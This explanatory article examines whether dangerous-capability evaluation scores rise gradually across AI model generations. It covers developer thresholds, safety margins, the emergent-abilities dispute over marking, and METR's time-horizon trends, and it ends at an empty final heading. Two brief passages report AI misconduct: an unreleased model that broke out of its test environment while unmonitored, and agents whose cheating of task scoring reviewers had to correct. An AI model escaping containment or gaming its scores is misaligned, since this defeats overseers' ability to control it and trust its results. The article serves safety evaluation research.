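# Do dangerous-capability scores rise gradually across AI model generations?

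## What are dangerous-capability scores, and what would a gradual rise look like?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of the tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, or a model's ability to work without supervision, which includes copying itself to new machines and doing AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

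Developers use dangerous-capability scores to decide when a model needs stronger protections. This practice is based on the assumption that dangerous abilities build up over several generations of models, so people who watch the scores will see a dangerous level coming before any model reaches it. Checking this assumption against the published scores requires some agreement on what a score measures and what counts as seeing a dangerous level coming.

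### The tests

In biology, evaluators might give a model illustrated questions about virology procedures that have gone wrong and compare its score with those of medical professionals. A common cyber test is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. For autonomy, METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own, built RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks scored relative to human experts' results. All three examples appear in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

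The cheapest test is a question set, such as LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Agent tasks cost more. The model receives tools and a job with many steps, and evaluators record whether it finishes. A cyber range is a large agent task in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack in a simulated computer network. Evaluators can count the steps it completes even if it never reaches the end. In an uplift study, which measures people's performance, some novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help, while a control group attempts it with ordinary online resources. The score is the difference in how well the two groups do.

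The later methods in that sequence are more realistic but take more resources. The Frontier Model Forum calls simulations of whole threat scenarios, including uplift studies, extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. A long series of comparable scores, one for each model, therefore has to come mostly from question sets and agent tasks, which connect only indirectly to real harm. Uplift studies can also overstate a model's danger, because the experimenters supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find alone, and they can miss a real effect if the sample is small.

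A score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available supporting software, and still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. A model that fails a test with this year's tools may pass it with next year's. So a jump in scores between two models can come partly from better elicitation, and a flat stretch can come from poor elicitation.

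### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or government, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area it tracks. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and while still in development if it reaches Critical. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level, it says it will stop developing such a model further. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Three appear in shortened form below, and the other concerns AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly sabotage the institutions relying on them.

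| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons; separately, a substitute for the rare experts needed for new weapons |
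| Cyber-attack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | No separate threshold |
| AI research | As useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automated AI research, for example a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly through automation |

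Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluations have much the same role in this framework as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They help establish whether a model has any of the capabilities named in advance, and developers base decisions about safeguards on the results.

Anthropic has changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still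 promises to delay in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The thresholds in the table are not scores, so somebody has to decide what marks on virology questions amount to "meaningful help to a novice". OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", which are levels of performance on automated tests, chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the real threshold. If a model stays below them, an internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it has not crossed the real threshold. If it exceeds them, the group can ask for deeper investigation, such as expert testing or laboratory studies, or recommend treating the real threshold as crossed. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024 and has since relied on a broader argument from all the evidence.

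Companies also sometimes treat a threshold as crossed out of precaution, so the announced date of a crossing can come before any model has the ability. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It took that position on its Astra model's cyber ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), some weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

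### The safety margin

Before releasing a model, the developer tests it and compares the result with the threshold. If the result is far enough below the threshold, the developer releases the model under existing safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed such a release when a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

How far is far enough? Suppose the measured ability is c and the threshold is T. Let e be the factor by which the test underestimates the model, and g the factor by which ability grows before the next test. The developer is safe until that next test if

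c × e × g < T

The margin, T divided by c, has to exceed e times g. Better elicitation shrinks e, but g depends on future growth in ability. A developer can put an upper limit on g only if that growth is reasonably regular, so choosing a margin relies on the assumption of gradual improvement. If ability can leap by an unknown amount between two tests, no margin is certain to be large enough, and the only sure option is not to build the model.

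Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the margin at a sixfold buffer in the scale of the model. A developer that retests after every fourfold increase would have a factor of 1.5 left for error. Anthropic abandoned the number a year later because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to say precisely how large the buffer should be. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also records that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The company was therefore relying on smooth improvement instead of a measured margin. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave as one limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities might change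 suddenly with scale.

The wider industry takes similar precautions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a modest benchmark gain needs no deep investigation when a model is far below a threshold, because even a large measurement error would not bring it close. That reasoning is weaker near the threshold, because a small benchmark gain may correspond to a large gain in the ability that matters. Many developers also run the full set of tests after a preset amount of improvement or time, however distant the threshold looks, partly to catch jumps that the benchmarks would miss.

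Risks before release now matter too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was replacing much of its framework after an unreleased model broke out of its test environment. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out controls for research and internal use as well as for release. If a model can do damage during training, a test just before release is too late to prevent it, so the warning has to come before training.

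### Two claims that are easy to run together

The argument "Capabilities improve gradually, so we will have warning" contains two claims. The gradual-rise claim is that scores rise from model to model without large unexplained leaps. The sufficient-warning claim is that this rise gives people enough time to notice it, agree on what they are seeing, and put safeguards in place.

The gradual-rise claim can be true while the sufficient-warning claim is false. Scores might rise in even steps, with a new model every two months, while the necessary safeguards take a year to build. Or they might rise evenly on a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Conversely, a score might stay at zero for several generations and then jump, but researchers who had tracked the component skills might have predicted the date and prepared for it. Evidence for one claim is therefore at best partial evidence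 for the other, and a smooth chart in a developer's report is mainly evidence about whether scores rise gradually.

### What counts as a precursor

A precursor is a sign in an earlier model that a capability was coming. A fairly generous rule accepts any one of these:

- **Success on the same test.** The previous model managed it some of the time. Say it completed a cyber range in one attempt out of ten, and its successor completes it in six.
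- **Success on easier or partial versions.** The previous model never finished the range but got through half of the steps, or finished a smaller network.
- **A forecast that held.** Someone had fitted a trend to earlier models, and the crossing fell within the error band of that trend.

The forecast has to come before the result, because a curve drawn afterwards can fit almost any data. Its error band also has to be narrow enough that the forecast could have been wrong. For example, a prediction that a model will cross some threshold between next month and 2040 would be right almost however capabilities developed.

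An earlier model's failure on the same test is weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacked the capability. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will fail ten in a row about 80% of the time, so a published score of zero may hide an early sign of the capability. An early sign can also go unseen because nobody ran the test on the earlier model until later, or because the developer kept the result private. Such a sign still supports the claim that scores rise gradually, even though it gave no warning at the time.

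The rule is generous, so if models cross a threshold with none of these signs, even though earlier models were properly tested, that would be serious evidence against gradual improvement. Crossing a threshold after one of the signs is only mild evidence for gradual improvement, and it doesn't show whether the sign appeared two years or two weeks earlier.

### Gradual on which axis?

Whether a rise looks gradual depends on the scale of the graph. A model's time horizon, for example, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. If the time horizon doubled with each generation, it could go from 15 minutes to 30 minutes, then to one, two, four and eight hours. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, these points lie on a straight line and the rise looks steady. On an ordinary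 axis, the early steps are barely visible, and the last step, from four hours to eight, is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

The algebra is short. If h₀ is the starting horizon and d the doubling time, the horizon after time t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

and taking logarithms gives

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d

which is a straight line with slope 1/d. On the ordinary axis, the gain over any fixed period is proportional to the level already reached, so it keeps growing.

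Steady doubling can reasonably be described as gradual on a logarithmic axis or explosive on an ordinary one. The logarithmic axis is better for prediction because steady doubling appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend, and departures from it are easy to spot. The ordinary axis may be closer to what people experience if the harm a model can do depends on the hours of skilled work it replaces.

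Even when scores rise in a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the warning time depends on how fast they double. Suppose a precursor first becomes visible at level p and the threshold lies at T. If scores double every d months, the warning time is d × log₂(T/p) months. If the first sign appears at an eighth of the threshold, three doublings remain, which gives 18 months of warning with a doubling time of six months, but only six months with a doubling time of two months. If work on a safeguard starts at the first sign and takes a year, the safeguard would be ready six months early in the first case and six months late in the second.

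## Why can steady improvement show up as a sudden jump in a score?

The shape of a curve depends on how evaluators mark the test as well as on the axis they plot it against. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, successive models can get better at every part of the task while still scoring zero. Scores may then rise sharply within a generation or two. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the recorded jumps come from marking. This affects whether evaluators can see a jump coming, because they can find signs of a marking-related jump by marking earlier models differently, while a jump in the ability itself may leave no such signs.

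### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. In a typical one, the score stays at random guessing through several tenfold increases in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), then climbs well above it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted that the larger models would fail too.

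Experts can also misjudge why a score stays flat. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without the design change they had suggested, using roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the marking was responsible. For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they measured the probability that each model gave to the right answer. On all six, this probability rose with model size even while the score stayed at chance. It was therefore an early sign of improvement in the smaller models, but the researchers couldn't use it to predict the size at which the score would take off. They also doubted that marking was the whole explanation. In a separate check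 on three BIG-Bench tasks that call for a written answer, the jumps still appeared when they used metrics that give partial credit.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the point about marking into a general argument. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with size, and that an answer has n tokens. If the marker requires all of them to be right, then

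accuracy ≈ pⁿ

which stays near zero over most of the range and then rises steeply. If the marker counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about n(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but its curves look much like the published ones.

Researchers tested whether the marking caused the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores by keeping the models' answers and changing only how they were marked. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the jump disappeared. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing marking. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The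 other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as the most probable, and zero otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces this second case to a simple example, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale but the test shows only whether that score has passed a cut-off.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately by changing how they scored image classifiers. The classifiers improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the ability all at once when a model got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

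The image experiments prove that marking alone can create a jump. The arithmetic results show that it probably did so in a famous case, though they rest on four models, the largest of which had 26 times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the next largest. Neither result covers every jump, and the paper leaves open that language models may have emergent abilities. Re-marking a test also doesn't make a model safer. An attack that fails at the last step may do little damage, so the all-or-nothing score can track harm better, but the partial score is useful because it starts rising earlier.

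### A chain of 32 steps

Agent tasks have the same structure as long sums, with steps in place of tokens. The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI uses, has 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes all 32 with probability p³². The last column of the table below gives a partial score, the average number of steps completed before the first failure.

| Success rate per step | Finishes the whole chain | Steps completed, on average |
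|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

If the four rows were four generations of a model, evaluators who record only completed chains would see almost nothing for two generations, then a modest score, then a model that usually succeeds. Evaluators who count steps would see the same models' scores roughly double with each generation. The nearly sixfold rise in completions, from 3.4% to 19%, took an improvement of only five percentage points in the success rate on each step.

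Real steps are rarely independent, and this can change the result a lot. An agent may notice that a step has failed and try again. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, allowing one retry per step at the same odds raises that to 96%, and its chance of finishing the chain rises from 0.1% to 27%. A second retry raises the chance of finishing to 77%. Better supporting software or a larger budget for each run could therefore produce a jump between two tests of the same model, even if its skill at any one attempt hasn't changed.

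Failures can also share a cause, which concentrates them in some runs. Suppose a model interprets the network correctly in half of its runs and succeeds at 99% of steps, but misinterprets it in the other half and succeeds at 81%. It succeeds at 90% of steps on average, for which the table gives a 3.4% chance of finishing. It actually finishes about 36% of the time, because most of its failed steps occur in the runs where it misinterprets the network.

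A single bottleneck can also produce a jump. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 31 steps and 5% of the time on one other, it finishes the chain in about 4% of runs. If its success rate on the weak step rises to 90%, it finishes in 66%. Partial scoring helps less here. If the hard step comes tenth, successive models will stall at nine steps, and the count won't show how close each is to passing the tenth. Evaluators would have to test that step on its own.

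### What few attempts hide

A long agent run is expensive, so evaluators may make only ten or so attempts per model. A model with a true success rate of 3.4%, as in the second row of the table, would fail all ten about 71% of the time. If the next model then succeeded even once, it would seem to have gained a new ability.

How much does a run of failures rule out? If a model fails n attempts in a row, the highest true success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

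1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 12 attempts at the 32-step chain, its true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. That corresponds to a success rate of about 95% at each step. If the next model reached 99% at each step, it would finish about nine of 12 runs, and a chart would show a rise from zero to nine. Ruling out an overall success rate above 3%, at the same confidence, would take 99 straight failures.

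Evaluators can look for rare successes with less work than repeating the whole test. They can count completed steps, or use a model's probabilities for harmful outputs instead of counting the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, describes how Jones and colleagues studied the highest such probabilities in a small sample of queries. These grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could estimate risks at up to a thousand times the sampled volume. Using probabilities suits single answers better than long agent runs, where a model could succeed by many different routes.

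### Jumps that better marking does not remove

Marking doesn't explain every jump, because some remain under a continuous measure. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same body of text. They compared the models' results on 12 tests with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the bend in the curve remained.

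This finding seems to conflict with the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, who made jumps disappear by using a continuous measure called the Brier score. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. In the new experiment the Brier score also improved before the bend, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement could occur without any gain in ability. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75, while a model that gives a random option 100% averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading its probabilities evenly, without getting any better at identifying the right answer.

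Past the bend, the scores climbed gradually rather than leaping to mastery, so evaluators who tested often enough would have seen the climb begin. Before the bend, the test gave no sign that it was coming. The loss value of 2.2 is of little use elsewhere because loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability across changes of scale and design if the training data stay fixed. A developer that changes its data between generations can't rely on loss in this way.

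Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo have since qualified their argument in a paper with a larger team, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, about 90% of questions showed a strong correlation (above 0.75) when the measure was the model's raw log-probability for the right answer. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only the options on offer, the share dropped to 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the link again, and the Brier score did not restore it. The link weakens because a model's choice also depends on how much probability it gives the wrong options, which fluctuates with scale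 in ways nobody had learned to predict.

Chance may also affect whether a score jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. They tested the models on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range. A researcher who trained one model at each size could get a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two clusters remained when the team switched to a continuous measure of error.

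The same team found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a real language model. They reset its upper layer, then trained it further with 80 different seeds. When a benchmark's multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version showed no split at 10%.

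If large models behave this way, a developer that trains one frontier model per generation sees only one outcome of a random process. The previous model might have had a 30% chance of acquiring the ability and failed to acquire it. In that case the probability was rising smoothly, but no test of the finished models could have revealed it. However, these experiments used small or partly reset models. A comparison of full training runs by van der Wal and colleagues, summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, found that abilities usually appear at similar stages whatever the seed, with some marked exceptions. Luck is a plausible source of surprises at the frontier, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

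By late 2026, neither original position had fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous measures, in errors on single examples, and inside models during training. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanism.

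### Averages that hide jumps

Marking can make smooth progress look sudden, but averaging across questions can also hide a sudden gain. Suppose five questions on a 100-question test all depend on one important laboratory skill. If a new model goes from lacking that skill to having it completely, the total rises by five points, which looks like ordinary, gradual progress.

Something like this happens throughout training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to six billion parameters and followed the error on individual tokens. The average error fell along a smooth curve. The error on a single token typically stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. Many tokens dropped early and progressively fewer did so later. If g is the typical shape of one drop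 and q(τ) is the share of tokens that drop at time τ, the overall rate of improvement at time t is

rate(t) ≈ ∫ q(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

The sum is smooth because the drops occur at different times. The researchers rebuilt the average curve from these two ingredients, and it closely matched the measured curve whether they varied training time, the amount of data or model size.

A token in its context is much smaller than a skill, so this result alone doesn't show that useful abilities appear suddenly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) come closer to showing this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. In experiments on arithmetic and English text, they grouped training examples whose errors rose and fell together. The groups corresponded to recognisable concepts, many of which the model learned in sudden steps that weren't visible in the overall curve.

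An average can also hide early signs of a jump when opposing trends cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on easy questions rose and then fell, while results on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends offset each other, so the total stayed flat. It rose sharply once results on easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict where the total would turn upwards, which they could not have done from the flat total alone.

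Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives a formula that predicts the average from a model's loss, but leaves predictions for individual tasks to future work. However, a safety threshold usually concerns a particular ability, and scores for separate skills are more likely than the average to reveal a dangerous one, so evaluators need to publish both.

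### What a fitted curve can predict

Forecasters often fit benchmark scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs and levels off. With z as the logarithm of training compute, the usual form is

score = s₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where s₀ is the starting level, H is the height of the climb, b sets its steepness and a sets its position. The shape suits a percentage score, which can't fall below zero or rise above 100.

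The formula is much more reliable for filling in the middle of a curve than for predicting the top from the bottom. Early in the climb, the second term is approximately H × eᵃ × e^(bz). H and eᵃ appear only as a product, so they can't be estimated separately from early scores. For example, if two curves start from zero and agree at the very bottom, but one has a ceiling of 90% and the other a ceiling of 30%, the second is at 2.8% when the first reaches 3.0%. Even a test with 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about half a percentage point at that level, so the scores would fit either curve. If every model so far has scored at chance, even the steepness can't be estimated.

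Fitted curves predict scores better when data are plentiful. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used data from thousands of models to fit sigmoid curves to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. For models that anyone can download, they fitted each curve to one period's releases and checked it against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, the curve kept shifting upward as newer models scored higher with the same compute.

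This is a real but narrow forecasting success. Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of compute that the two periods shared, so the result applies only to new models of a familiar size. Frontier models are often larger than any in the data and may use new training methods, which the researchers accept could shift the whole curve. On average, the sigmoid missed its target share by 2.2 percentage points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6, so on that measure knowing compute improved the forecast less than one might expect.

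Predictions for individual tasks have been less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data on how task scores relate to pre-training loss. A linear law fitted closely in 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

Snell and colleagues made some progress on forecasting when a flat score will start to rise. They gave small models extra training on the task in question, which brings out the ability in weaker models than would otherwise have it. By measuring how far different amounts of extra training moved the point where scores started to rise, they could predict whether the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times more compute. That is useful warning, though it falls short of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first safety policy.

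Changes inside a model might give even earlier warning, because some internal mechanisms form before the behaviour they support. So far, nearly all the evidence for this comes from researchers who already knew when the ability had appeared and went back through saved versions of the model to find what came before it.

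## How steadily has the length of tasks that AI agents complete grown?

The time horizon has a longer record than any other score relevant to dangerous capabilities. METR introduced it in March 2025, with results for models as far back as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. The measure matters for safety because a model that can finish days of skilled work alone could do much of an AI researcher's job, or run a long operation without human direction. AISI applies the same method to cyber-attack tasks. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, which could hide progress on any one hard task. But its tasks range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours, so for most of the record each new model has had some tasks near the limit of its ability.

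### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

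These timings are rough. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

METR then connects the model to software that gives it tools and keeps it working step by step. After adjusting this setup on a few practice tasks, METR runs the agent six independent times on every task in a separate test set. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring and correct those scores.

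The next step is to turn the passes and fails into a curve. For each model, METR fits

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability p gives

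t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded horizons for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 succeeds in 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 26% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

METR calculates the error band by redrawing its task families, tasks and attempts at random many times, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Because every model faces nearly the same tasks, a poor choice tends to shift all the horizons in the same direction, which affects the growth rate less than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this.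 Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be off if METR's stronger professionals timed the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

A horizon is also an average, which can hide abrupt changes on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The next gain in the horizon may come from a few tasks that move from one group to another. For example, on a research-engineering task that involves training a small chat model, METR recorded a success rate of 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. If each model had six attempts, the true rates could have been as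 close as 39% and 61%, but that would still be a large change for one generation.

### From two seconds to a working week

The table gives the 50% horizons of selected models, with 95% intervals in brackets. Nearly all of these models set a record when they were released. In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with a suite of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

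| Model | Released | First suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | about 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 1.8 h (0.8–3.9) | |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 2.9 h (1.4–6.9) | |
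| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | | 12 h (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | | at least 16 h (8.5–55) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the Mythos figures from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 reflects a correction METR made in March 2026. Until then, its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. METR calculated the revised-suite figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 before the correction, so the later ones are probably a little high. Cotra puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours.

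The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable on this suite. As of its May 2026 update, METR had also published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2, in less than eight years. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the working-week figure is less certain than the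 minutes and hours in the table.

### The trend has steepened

METR's later estimates of the doubling time for recent models are much shorter than the original seven months. The last column below converts each estimate into growth over a year.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
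| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models, longer tasks | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9) | 10-fold |

Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the first suite gave a doubling time of 165 days. The revised suite gave 131 days, about a fifth less, for a largely overlapping set of models, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. For the whole period since 2019, both suites gave 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models and used their original figures in both calculations.

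The rest of the change seems real, since growth had also sped up on the first suite. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and Greenblatt had thought this might bring a jump to an eight-hour horizon by then. Measured progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

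*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, also attributed the faster rate to reinforcement learning, which developers could scale up quickly because they had been using very little computing power on it. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is somewhat longer than the 89 days it had given for models since 2024, but it comes from a different set of tasks and is too uncertain to establish a slowdown. Its interval corresponds to growth of between about 5-fold and 50-fold a year.

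### How far the records lay from the trend

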